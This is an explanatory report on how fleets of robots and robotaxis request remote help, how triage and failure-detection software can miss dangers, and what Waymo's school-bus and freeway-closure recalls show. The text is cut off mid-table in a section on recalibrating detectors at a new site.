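# Silent failures and misjudged urgency in software that ranks robot help requests

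## How robots ask for help and where a danger can be lost

Robotaxis, driverless trucks, delivery robots and warehouse arms do most of their work without human control, but the companies that run them keep remote operators for situations the robots handle badly. A remote operator answers a robot's questions, guides it or takes control of it from a distance. A help request is a message from a robot, or from software monitoring it, that asks for a remote operator. One operator may serve dozens of robots, so someone or something has to decide which robot gets attention first. In a large fleet, triage software does this. Named after the sorting of patients in an emergency ward, it collects help requests, gives each an urgency score and ranks them by score.

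The software can raise a false alarm, flagging a problem when nothing is wrong, which wastes an operator's time. It can also miss a danger, either by not flagging it or by flagging it too late for anyone to act. False alarms are easy to count because each one ends with an operator looking at a healthy robot, but misses are much harder. Many misses may start before the triage software has received anything.

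### One request, step by step

The wording of real help requests rarely becomes public, but one did in 2026. A Waymo robotaxi had encountered a school bus, and its driving software sent a remote operator in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The operator answered no, and the car then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to US National Transportation Safety Board findings reported in School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*.

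A help request begins when the robot's policy, the learned program that turns its observations into actions, encounters something it handles poorly. The cause is often distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model learned from and those it now faces. For example, in *IIFL*, Datta, Hoque and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated robot on 100 demonstrations of a route through a maze, then added a sideways wind that was not in the demonstrations. The wind pushed the robot to the edge of a corridor, the policy had no example of how to get back, and the robot reached the goal in none of 100 trials.

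Next, software has to detect the trouble. It may use the policy's own measure of uncertainty or a failure detector, a program that monitors the policy as it runs and raises an alarm when the task appears to be failing. Both methods usually produce a number, and a request is sent only when that number crosses a threshold engineers set in advance. Making the threshold more sensitive reduces misses but causes more false alarms. The triage software then scores the request, which waits until an operator opens and answers it.

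Companies carry out these steps differently. Seven of them described their arrangements in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that its trucks trigger the request and that its specialists can offer only information or advice. A Motional car comes to a safe stop and sends a description of its situation with a proposed plan, which the operator approves or replaces. According to Waymo's letter, its cars send questions even when they could confidently proceed, and their software settles the vast majority of those questions before a person replies. The number of requests therefore does not measure how many dangers arose.

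The wait matters because conditions can change before help arrives. Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", far longer than the 150 to 250 milliseconds a message typically takes to travel one way. If no answer comes, an automated vehicle should reach a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state for a vehicle that cannot continue. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if the specialist never responds, for instance by pulling off the freeway. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the general rule that a robot needs a safe way to wait if handing over to a person takes longer than the remaining safety margin. Stopping is not always safe, because a legged robot that freezes mid-stride may fall over.

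These fallbacks protect against a slow operator, but much less against software that has misread the scene, because the same software determines whether the car stops and whether it sends a request. Waymo's operators do not passively watch cars for signs of trouble. According to Tesla's letter, its operators monitor a queue of requests, internal software assigns them to cars, and they cannot connect to a car at will; help comes when the driving software or a rider requests it. Apart from the rider, nobody in that arrangement has a reason to look at a robotaxi whose software has detected no problem.

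### How Fleet-DAgger ranks robots

None of the seven letters explains how the software orders its queue, but academic work offers ranking rules that anyone can read. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents one such rule for sharing a few human supervisors among many robots that all run the same policy and learn from each intervention. The system is old by the field's standards, but the paper describes every step that companies keep private in commercial systems.

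The software ranks robots with a priority function, p̂(s, π), which takes a robot's current state s and the current policy π and returns a number from zero upward. At each time step, the software scores every robot and sorts them. A supervisor who is already helping a robot stays for a minimum time, and longer if that robot still ranks high. Any free supervisor goes to the highest-scoring robot that has no help yet. A robot with a priority of zero gets no supervisor, even if some are idle.

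Different priority functions give different algorithms. The one that Hoque and colleagues proposed goes by the initials C.U.R., and it ranks robots in this order:

- **Constraint violation.** The robot is in a fault state from which it cannot make progress, such as lying on the ground. It needs a hard reset, meaning that a person has to put it right.
- **Uncertainty.** Several neural networks, each trained on a different sample of the data, propose an action. The more their proposals differ, the higher the score.
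- **Risk.** Another network, the safety critic, estimates the probability that the robot will violate a constraint.

Uncertainty and risk each have a cut-off below which the software treats them as zero. In the simulations, the risk cut-off was 0.5. If a walking robot has an estimated 40 percent chance of falling and the networks agree on its next action, its priority is therefore zero and it does not ask for help. The risk estimate is also based on few examples of failure. The safety critic's initial training data for the simulated four-legged robot held 19,938 recorded steps, of which 63 were violations. For a robot hand that turns a cube, 47 of 19,954 steps were violations. Hoque and colleagues compensated by showing violations to the network far more often than they occurred. This helps the network learn from the failures in the data but cannot add kinds of failure that the data lacks.

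The ranking puts a robot that has already fallen ahead of one that is about to fall. This order suits the quantity the algorithm tries to maximise, "return on human effort", which is roughly the fleet's completed work divided by the human time spent helping, because an idle robot completes no work. On a pavement the same order could be wrong, because supervisors would help a delivery robot lying harmlessly on its side before one heading for the kerb. C.U.R. also gives fallen robots zero priority during an initial period, so that supervisors spend their time producing training data instead. Hoque and colleagues note that a different objective, such as minimising violations, might suit a safety-critical system, and anyone using the method on public roads would need one.

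In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors over 10,000 time steps, C.U.R. completed more tasks than the alternatives in all three test environments, and its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times higher. With only one supervisor for the 100 robots, though, robots failed faster than the supervisor could reset them. The advantage was also small in a physical trial with four robot arms and two people, partly because the uncertainty score produced false alarms. People pushed a block in whichever of several good directions they liked, so the networks disagreed even when the robot needed no help. The study also assumed that supervisors have perfect awareness and switch between robots instantly over a network without delay, so its results show little about what happens to a request while a real person is busy.

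Datta and colleagues fixed part of the uncertainty problem a year later. They compared two models' whole distributions over possible actions, so that two equally good actions no longer counted as uncertainty. Their ranking puts uncertainty first and hard resets second. It has no risk term, so a robot with low uncertainty that is about to fall gets no priority until it has fallen.

### What newer fleet systems change

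More recent work has mostly changed who or what starts a request, and who receives it. In *ARMADA* (2025), a failure detector monitors several robots at once, and the system assigns an idle operator to any robot that crosses a single threshold derived from successful runs. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) matches each failure to an operator by skill, past performance and workload. The match matters because a remote operator cannot pick a cable up off the floor, however quickly the request arrives. For road vehicles, *FleetAgent* (2026) tries to identify which vehicles are likely to need an operator from compact messages they send over the network.

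*HELP* (2026) describes a system in which two people supervise twelve robots, one person remotely and the other on the floor. A predictive model can flag a robot for takeover, and so can the floor operator, using a small Bluetooth keyboard. The floor operator does not depend on the robot's report and can catch a failure that the model overlooks. This arrangement suits twelve robots in one room but would not be feasible for cars spread across a city.

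### Seventy operators and three thousand cars

Waymo gives the clearest public picture of the scale involved. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put its fleet at 3,000 vehicles and its remote operators at about 70 as of February 17, 2026. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), an account of a San Francisco hearing, says the company employs 70 operators. Waymo's own statement and its letter to the senator both say that about 70 are on duty worldwide at any given time, and the company's wording is the better guide. Keeping 70 operators on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours a week, or nearly 300 people at an assumed 40 hours each, so Waymo must have several times 70 operators in total.

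Dividing 3,000 by 70 gives about 43 vehicles for each operator on duty. This is only a rough indication of workload, because not every car is on the road at once and the 70 include a specialist team that deals with collisions, police and towing. Waymo keeps its actual operator-to-vehicle ratios confidential. The fleet has since grown. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report that it stood at roughly 4,000 in October 2026. At 43 vehicles per operator, the planned 20,000 cars would require about 465 operators on duty. Waymo expects its operator numbers to grow more slowly than its fleet, because its cars send fewer requests per mile as the software improves. Fewer requests are welcome if the cars really need less help, but the count would fall in the same way if the software had only become more confident in its own decisions.

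### Three ways to lose a danger

A danger can drop out of this chain before an operator sees it in three ways.

In a silent failure, the robot raises no alarm and sends no help request, so the triage software has nothing to rank. This happens either because nothing on board registered the problem or because a monitored value did not cross the threshold for requesting help. Adding a failure detector helps only if it does not miss the same problems as the robot's control policy. A dirty camera, for example, can mislead both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. An independent check could reveal such a danger, because it tests the robot's state without using the robot's own report and is unlikely to fail for the same reason.

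The request may arrive and receive too low a score. Here the information reached the triage software, which put it behind less important matters.

A score that was right when the software assigned it may also become wrong while the request waits. A car stopped in a quiet lane is a routine matter until, ten minutes later, an ambulance needs the lane. KQED reports that during a San Francisco blackout in December 2025, Waymo cars idled while their requests waited, and stalled cars blocked the path of emergency vehicles. Unless the software rescores waiting requests, one that has become urgent is still ranked by its old score.

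(The school bus request fits none of these. It reached an operator, who gave the wrong answer, and better triage would not have helped.)

How much each kind of failure matters depends on numbers that nobody outside the companies has. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their operators step in, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Even a full count would cover only the requests that robots sent. As an illustration, suppose a fleet meets 1,000 dangerous situations and operators reach every highly ranked one in time.

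| What happens (all figures assumed) | Dangers | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| The robot sends no request | 100 | 100 |
| Request ranked high, operator in time | 855 | 0 |
| Request ranked low, operator still in time | 27 | 0 |
| Request ranked low, operator too late | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 118 |

The software underrated some of the 45 low-ranked requests from the start, and others became dangerous while they waited. Operators reach 27 of the 45 anyway, perhaps because the queue happens to be short. The remaining 18 bring the total number of misses to 118, and better ranking could not have prevented the other 100.

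This fleet's request log shows 900 dangers and 882 timely answers, a success rate of 98 percent. The true rate is 88.2 percent, because the log omits 100 dangers that the robots never reported. Perfect ranking would raise the true rate only to 90 percent, while halving the number of silent failures would raise it to 93.1 percent. In that case, 50 dangers would stay hidden and 19 of the 950 reported ones would still go wrong at the old rate of 2 percent, so total misses would fall from 118 to 69.

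The conclusion depends on the assumed share of silent failures. If ranking still loses 2 percent of reported dangers, it causes more misses than silent failures do only when fewer than about 20 dangers in 1,000 go unreported. That threshold is higher for a fleet with a worse queue. If operators came too late for 15 percent of reported dangers, ranking and delay would cause 135 misses, compared with the original 100 silent failures, and the queue would be the first thing to fix.

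## Robots that act wrongly and report no problem

Software can easily recognise trouble from the readings of a jammed robot arm or a car that has lost a tyre. A robot that smoothly carries out the wrong action may produce no such readings. If its policy assigns high confidence to that action, its uncertainty score stays low and no help request goes out. This can happen because a policy's confidence does not measure its chance of success.

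### What confidence measures

Many robot policies learn by imitation. Engineers record people doing a task, then train the policy to give a high probability to what the person did in each recorded situation. Training maximises the sum of log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs of situation s and action a. This sum does not measure whether the action worked, such as whether the box reached the shelf or the car stopped in time. If the trained policy later gives one action a probability of 99 percent, this roughly means that the input resembles recorded situations in which people nearly always took that action. The chance that the action will work could be far lower.

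Comparing several networks, as Fleet-DAgger does, measures whether the networks agree with one another. A standard identity from statistics shows what that leaves out. Suppose several networks propose actions f₁, f₂ and so on, their average proposal is f̄, and the right action is y. Then:

average of (fₖ − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + average of (fₖ − f̄)²

The left side is the networks' average squared error. The middle term is the error that all the networks share, which software cannot compute without knowing the right action. The last term is their disagreement, which software can compute while the robot works. Suppose five networks output steering angles of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees when the safe angle is −10 degrees. Their disagreement is 0.004 and their shared squared error is 144. An uncertainty score based on disagreement would give this car one of the lowest scores in the fleet.

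Measuring disagreement between networks is still useful, because networks trained on different samples of the data often disagree where examples are scarce. The disagreement score therefore catches many unfamiliar situations, but it cannot catch an error present in all the samples or one caused by a camera that all the networks share. Scores that measure how unusual an input looks may also miss dangerous scenes that look familiar and flag strange ones that are harmless.

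### Erratic failures and consistent ones

In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) sort failures by whether the policy's behaviour is consistent over time. In an erratic failure, the plan keeps changing. For example, a robot that could pass an obstacle on either side may keep switching sides until it hits the obstacle. In what they call a task progression failure, the plan is consistent but does not accomplish the task. The robot may drift off course, confidently put an object in the wrong place, or stall because the policy keeps producing nearly the same output.

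The monitoring system Sentinel looks for erratic failures by comparing the robot's successive plans. It looks for consistent failures by using a vision-language model, which can answer questions about video, to judge the robot's progress. It needs both methods because comparing plans doesn't catch a robot that keeps to a mistaken plan.

Agia and colleagues consider erratic failures more urgent than consistent ones, since a jittering arm may knock things over, while a consistent failure takes longer to recognise and can wait longer for a response. That is reasonable for the household and laboratory tasks they had in mind, but it would be a poor assumption for vehicles. A car heading steadily into a closed lane is failing consistently, and someone may have only seconds to intervene.

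### How the error gets in

Some consistent failures begin with a hidden sensor fault. A joint sensor that slips by two degrees is harder to detect than a camera that goes dark, because its readings stay within the normal range and change smoothly as the arm moves. At the end of a 70-centimetre arm, two degrees amounts to about 2.4 centimetres, enough for the gripper to close beside a pen instead of on it. According to the sensor, the hand is where the policy meant to put it, and a failure detector that reads the same sensor receives the same wrong position.

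The software can also misread the scene or misjudge what it has detected even when the sensors work perfectly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, describes cars that might slow down without stopping after detecting a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road. Their software would have passed a test of whether it could detect water.

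A policy can respond to an unfamiliar situation as if it were a familiar one. A neural network produces an output for every input, using the features it learned in training, and those features may not capture what is new about a scene. Koopman gives an example in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. A stop sign on a school bus, or in a crossing guard's hand, has a different meaning from one on a post, where a driver stops and then goes when the way is clear. A policy that had learned mainly from signs on posts might also stop and then go beside a school bus, with high confidence, while a child is still in the road. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, says he would expect this sort of mistake from a system that learns driving end to end. He does not claim that it caused Waymo's incidents, and Waymo gives another explanation.

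Finally, a robot may treat a task as finished when it is not. Software usually judges completion by something easier to measure than the real goal. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), an audit of the hand-written rules that score robots in simulated benchmarks, describes a task in which a robot has to shake a bottle. The rule reports success once the robot has lifted the bottle 3 centimetres off the table, even if it never shakes it. One benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0, keeps a test scenario only if a scripted expert passes the rule in it. This confirms that the rule accepts a good attempt but doesn't test whether it rejects a bad one.

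A warehouse robot with such a rule would record the job as done and move to the next, and an operator would have no reason to check. The mistake can also make later policies more confident if engineers train them on the robot's records, because an attempt wrongly marked as a success becomes another example of correct behavior.

### False successes in a simulated test

In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) tested how much evidence of a false success remains in the robot's own data. A scripted controller ran a simulated two-armed robot on two tasks, passing a cube from one arm to the other and inserting a peg into a socket. Bedi shifted and turned the objects slightly and varied their friction so that some attempts failed for physical reasons.

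A simple check of the robot's joint data, standing in for one a real robot might run, determined whether the robot reported success on each attempt. The simulator's record of the object's final position showed whether the attempt had actually succeeded. For each task, Bedi kept 500 attempts in which the robot had reported success. Of these, 238 cube attempts (48 percent) and 159 peg attempts (32 percent) had actually failed. These rates come from a deliberately simple check and deliberate disturbances, so they don't indicate how often working robots make this mistake.

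Bedi then trained two detectors to find the false successes. One used 39 statistics about the speeds of the twelve arm joints. The other used the object's horizontal position, vertical position and apparent size in a camera image of the final scene. The counts below are calculated from the rates Bedi reports for 150 test attempts at each task.

| Task | Data used | False successes caught | Real successes wrongly rejected |
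|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a cube | Joint speeds | 69 of 71 (97%) | 2 of 79 |
| Passing a cube | Final image | 70 of 71 (99%) | 1 of 79 |
| Inserting a peg | Joint speeds | 31 of 48 (65%) | 19 of 102 |
| Inserting a peg | Final image | 45 of 48 (94%) | 1 of 102 |

Either kind of data was enough for the cube. For the peg, relying on joint speeds missed 17 of 48 failures and produced 19 false alarms. The arm moves much the same whether the peg is properly inserted or standing beside its socket, but a picture shows where the peg is. Bedi also added force data to the joint data and found no measurable improvement.

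Even the joint-speed results are probably too good. Bedi's simulator added no sensor noise, so the detector could use differences that a real robot's sensors would not pick up. During the first part of the cube task, one measure of joint speed averaged 0.8598 in real successes and 0.8608 in false ones. The detector could use this gap of 0.001 because it was about as large as the spread within each group. Assuming real sensors added random variation of 0.01, the spread would grow to about ten times the gap, and the two groups would overlap almost completely. Bedi therefore calls the 97 and 65 percent figures optimistic upper bounds.

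There are other reasons for caution. The cube failures changed the weight that the arm was carrying, so Bedi regards them as ordinary failures with a wrong label rather than truly silent ones. In the peg task, the controller knew the peg's true position and steered towards it, so the arm's movements contained information that a learned policy might not supply. The study also covers only two tasks and one random seed. Detection by camera was easy because the software could pick out the object by colour in a clean simulated image. A dirty lens or a gripper blocking the view would presumably lower the 94 percent figure. The gap between the two kinds of data in the peg task is the more useful result. Even under unusually favourable conditions, a detector limited to the arm's own movements missed about a third of the failures the robot had reported as successes.

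### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached a school bus from a side street. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued down the other side. The agency, which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, learned of the event from a media report. It thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's software was driving about two million miles a week.

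NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the Austin school district put stop-arm cameras on all its buses in 2016. No bus driver had told the district's police about Waymo cars. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* quotes the assistant police chief as saying that officers discovered the nature of the violations when they reviewed the video after the Atlanta incident. The footage included passings from as early as the first week of classes in August. In one from November, a car stopped for a student and then accelerated before the student was out of the road.

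Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that the company's field monitoring also identified an event on September 22 in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. In October, engineers investigating a rising rate of such events found a cause. The software has a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. After a change in how the software predicted other road users' behavior, it could classify a car yielding to a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and therefore direct the car to move.

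This is an example of a consistent failure. The car responded to the bus, began to yield and then followed a rule that was sensible in other places. Waymo has not published the software's confidence during these events, but they could have happened even if it was high. Waymo says the sensors that detect pedestrians and prevent collisions remained fully functional, so a sensor fault does not explain the failure.

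The software defect may not explain every case. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with a software release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and that the first event it knows of was on September 22, but Austin's footage goes back to August. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA's defects office to Waymo, reports that the Austin district alone had documented 19 passings by late November. Some passings may have had a different cause, or Waymo's list may have been incomplete.

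Waymo installed a correction across the fleet between November 5 and November 17. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports the district's complaint that five more incidents occurred in November, after Waymo had said the problem was fixed. Those five are fairly weak evidence against the correction, because some of the cars could still have been running the old software. The passing on December 1 is stronger evidence, because it happened after the installation period. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* quotes the district as saying that the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute when the car went by.

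The recall, filed on December 10 for 3,067 vehicles, therefore covered cars that already had the new software, and it did not end the illegal passes. The district's total had reached 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Another followed on March 25, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) added it to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

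In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal review, covering 2,895 vehicles, of whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency found most of the incidents came after the correction was complete. Austin's figures up to mid-January do not show that pattern, since 19 of the 24 passings had happened by late November. NHTSA must be counting later incidents, incidents elsewhere or both. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Because every Austin bus has a camera, the lack of citations there is meaningful evidence of improvement, although school buses run much less in the summer. It is weaker evidence for cities where a passing is recorded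 only if a witness films it.

At least one of the cars asked for help. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) confirms that the car in the January 12 incident sent a question, which an operator answered wrongly, so that passing was not a silent failure. The public record does not show whether the other cars asked. NHTSA's account of the Atlanta event and Waymo's recall report neither mention a help request nor rule one out, so the remaining cars may have sent nothing or may have received a wrong answer. The NTSB is still investigating the Austin incidents, and until it publishes more, nobody outside Waymo can say how many of them were silent failures.

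Waymo has a serious defence. None of the passings led to a collision, and Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told Axios that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports his statement that the cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters every week and do better around buses than human drivers do. He also pointed out that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 school bus violations a year.

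Koopman disputes the comparison with people. His back-of-the-envelope estimate puts Waymo's record on school bus violations at perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. The estimate is only rough, but the 10,000 violations do not refute it, because human drivers in Austin cover far more miles than Waymo's cars. The pedestrian figure does not settle the dispute even if it is correct, because it counts injuries of all kinds, not illegal passings. Settling it would require the number of times Waymo cars and human drivers each met a bus with its stop arm out, and Waymo's "thousands" of encounters is too vague for that.

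Waymo's figure does explain why the problem was hard to see. The cars had thousands of encounters a week and a few dozen known passings, so they must have behaved properly nearly every time, and a fault this rare hardly changes a fleet's average safety record. Koopman observes that the reports came mainly from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to see a car pass a bus.

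### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), for a later recall, lists one event on April 11 and five on April 19 in Phoenix in which cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. The company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its operation handled closures.

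On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again. In June, Waymo recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles that could drive on freeways without a person inside to take over. It began installing new software on June 16 and began returning to freeways on June 25.

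Waymo attributes the Bay Area entries to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It does not say how many cars made each mistake. Software that never recognised the construction zone had no basis for requesting help with it. If the software recognised the cones but ranked another hazard above them, it had the relevant information but would have sent a request only if it had also classed its choice as uncertain.

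The seven cars that made this mistake in one day were all running the same generation of software, so they were likely to share its errors, as networks trained on the same data are. Monitoring software that looked for a car behaving differently from the others might have found nothing unusual, because they all behaved alike.

There is less public information about this case than about the school buses. Waymo's report starts with the committee's meetings. It does not say whether Waymo's own monitoring, a passenger, a road crew or the police first noticed the cars, or whether any of the thirteen cars sent a help request. The remedy includes changes that allow "more Remote Assistance capability" once a car has entered a freeway construction zone, which suggests that Waymo wanted operators to be able to do more there. It does not show whether an operator was already involved in April or May.

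## Software that tries to detect failure while the robot works

Failure detectors differ mainly in the data from which they compute a failure score. That choice largely determines which failures they miss.

Recent research mostly concerns robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models such as OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. These large policies turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers usually test a detector on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks, and sometimes on a real arm. None of the results below come from road vehicles.

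A run is one attempt at a task. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that set off an alarm and the share of successful runs that did not. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. For both measures, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so a detector with a high AUROC can still miss failures or raise false alarms if its threshold is badly chosen.

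### What different detectors measure

Some detectors measure how much the robot's current observations differ from those in successful runs. In a simple version, engineers record the policy's internal summary of each moment in successful runs and group the summaries into clusters. The score is the distance from the current summary to the nearest cluster centre. Random network distillation (RND) uses two networks. One has fixed random weights, and engineers train the other to reproduce its outputs on successful runs. The trained network makes larger errors on unfamiliar inputs, so its error serves as the score.

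Neither method needs examples of failure, and both suit problems such as a camera knocked out of place. They can still miss failures that look familiar and flag harmless novelty. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, ran π0.5 in 12 altered versions of LIBERO that changed the objects' positions, their appearance or the background. RND's AUROC ranged from 0.542 to 0.968 across these versions. The clustering method's AUROC fell as low as 0.362, which means successful runs in that version usually lay further from the clusters than failed ones.

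Other detectors compare successive plans. Sentinel uses a method called STAC, which measures the distance between the old plan and the new one where they overlap. It misses a robot that keeps to a mistaken plan. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) reports a common example from tests in which π0 planned 50 actions, carried out five and then planned again. π0 often repeated the same unsuccessful grasp, with each plan closely resembling the last. OpenVLA more often stopped moving. STAC cannot monitor the usual form of OpenVLA, which plans only one action at a time and so leaves no overlap to compare.

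A detector called FIPER measures the spread of possible plans at a single moment. Policies such as π0 start from random noise, so running one several times on the same image gives several plans. FIPER divides the space around the gripper into cells and computes the entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of plans that put the gripper in a given cell. For five plans, the entropy ranges from 0, when they all use one cell, to log 5, or about 1.61, when each uses a different cell. FIPER combines this measure with a novelty score like RND's. The spread shows when the policy has no settled next action but, like disagreement between networks, it cannot reveal an error that all the plans share.

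Lee and Har keep the noise fixed, make small random changes to the policy's weights, and use the disagreement between the resulting copies as the score. If the training data firmly determined the right action, these changes should make little difference. In one failed run, the policy picked up a bowl and put it where the plate had been in training, although the plate had moved. The score crossed the threshold before the task failed. Across the 12 altered versions, this method had an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.814 for ordinary sampling.

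A probe is a small network that reads the numbers a policy computes on the way from image to action. SAFE, the best-known example, learns from runs labelled only as successes or failures, so its training treats every moment of a failed run as failure, even those before anything went wrong. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, designed a probe to avoid this. Their training method pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful one. It then finds the moment when the failed run's score rises most sharply and pushes the average score after that moment above the average before it, so nobody has to mark when the failure began. Labelling every moment of a failed run as failure instead lowered balanced accuracy by about 19 percentage points.

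A probe can catch a consistent mistake if it was trained on similar ones. It has little basis for recognising a new kind of failure, and it may miss a fault that does not show up in the policy's inputs, such as a slipped joint sensor.

Vision-language models, like the one in Sentinel, can detect consistent failures, but only once the failure is visible, and they have difficulty with small visual differences. They are also slow. Park and colleagues tested one that took 2.3 seconds per judgement, long enough for a car at 30 mph to travel about 31 metres. Their own probe took a thousandth of a second and had a balanced accuracy of 0.843, compared with 0.712 for the vision-language model. However, the comparison put the vision-language model at a disadvantage, because a whole run was classified as a failure if even one frame was judged a failure.

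World models predict what will happen after a planned action. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a video world model the current image and the planned actions, and the model outputs a compact description of the expected scene. A second network turns the sequence of these descriptions into a failure score. The sequence matters because an object on the table is normal before a grasp but a sign of failure after the arm has tried to lift it. A version that scored each moment separately was close to guessing on real robots. Foresight can flag an action before its bad result is visible, unless the world model predicts that result wrongly or the camera will not show it.

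*REAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector that scores the current image with a predictor that scores the expected result of the next actions, and flags a failure if either raises an alarm. Removing the planned actions from the predictor's input lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.764 to 0.603. Looking further ahead did not help, as balanced accuracy stayed between 0.826 and 0.837 whether the predictor looked one step ahead or thirty.

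### Setting a threshold with conformal calibration

Most of these teams choose thresholds by conformal calibration. In its simplest form, engineers collect n successful runs and record the highest failure score that each one reached. They choose a tolerable false-alarm rate, α, and sort the n scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score in position k, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. A later run sets off an alarm if its score exceeds this value.

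If the robot makes one more successful run under the same conditions, there are 100 scores, and the new one is equally likely to hold any rank among them. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 96th to 100th, which has a probability of 5 in 100. This works for any failure score, even a badly designed one, but it requires exchangeability, which means that the new run could have swapped places with any calibration run without changing the probabilities.

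The 5 percent is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that engineers might have collected. A threshold from any one set will usually have a true false-alarm rate between 2 and 10 percent. At α = 0.05, engineers need at least 19 successful runs to get a threshold at all, because with 18 runs k is 19 and there is no 19th score.

The calculation uses only successful runs, so it cannot limit how many failures the detector misses. If a detector gave every run a random number between 0 and 1, conformal calibration would set its threshold near 0.95. The detector would flag about 5 percent of successful runs, which is within the guarantee, but it would also flag only about 5 percent of failed runs and miss the other 95 percent. Park and colleagues state the guarantee as a limit on false alarms in successful runs. Raising α lowers the threshold and catches more failures, but only a test on failed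 runs can show how many.

Calibration runs wrongly recorded as successes can make the detector miss more failures. Suppose that 10 of the 99 runs were really failures, like the false successes in Bedi's simulated tasks, and that they have the ten highest scores. The 95th score is then the sixth lowest of those ten. A new failure of the same sort has a 6 in 11 chance of scoring no higher, so the detector would miss more than half of such failures. Someone therefore has to confirm that the calibration runs succeeded.

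Even a detector that keeps its false-alarm rate to 5 percent can produce many false alarms. If a fleet did 5,000 jobs a day and failed at 50 of them, a detector that caught 80 percent of failures would give 40 correct alarms. It would also give about 248 false ones, 5 percent of the 4,950 successful jobs, so only about one alarm in seven would be correct. Laboratory tests rarely show this problem because the robots in them commonly fail in 20 to 50 percent of runs.

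Many detectors use a threshold that changes during the run, since scores may rise during a difficult grasp even when nothing is wrong. Engineers need to limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole run, not just at each moment. With 20 independent checks, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Checks on successive moments are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but it would still exceed 5 percent.

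Combining detectors also weakens the limit on false alarms. Liu and colleagues set α at 0.15 for each half of their system. If either half can raise the alarm, the combined false-alarm rate can reach 30 percent even when each half stays within its limit. In one test with OpenVLA, the system flagged 21 of 75 successful runs, or 28 percent, and missed 13 of 75 failures. Requiring both halves to agree would have reduced the false alarms to 6 but raised the misses to 34.

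### Moving to a new site

A new site can break the symmetry that conformal calibration depends on. Different lighting, a different floor or a new camera may change the scores of all runs, while the threshold stays the same. The table gives an example with assumed figures, in which scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10 and the threshold of 0.464 gives 5 percent false alarms at the original site.

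| Site (all figures assumed) | Average score, successful runs | Average score, failed runs | False alarms | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original site | 0.30 | 0.60 | 5% | 9% |
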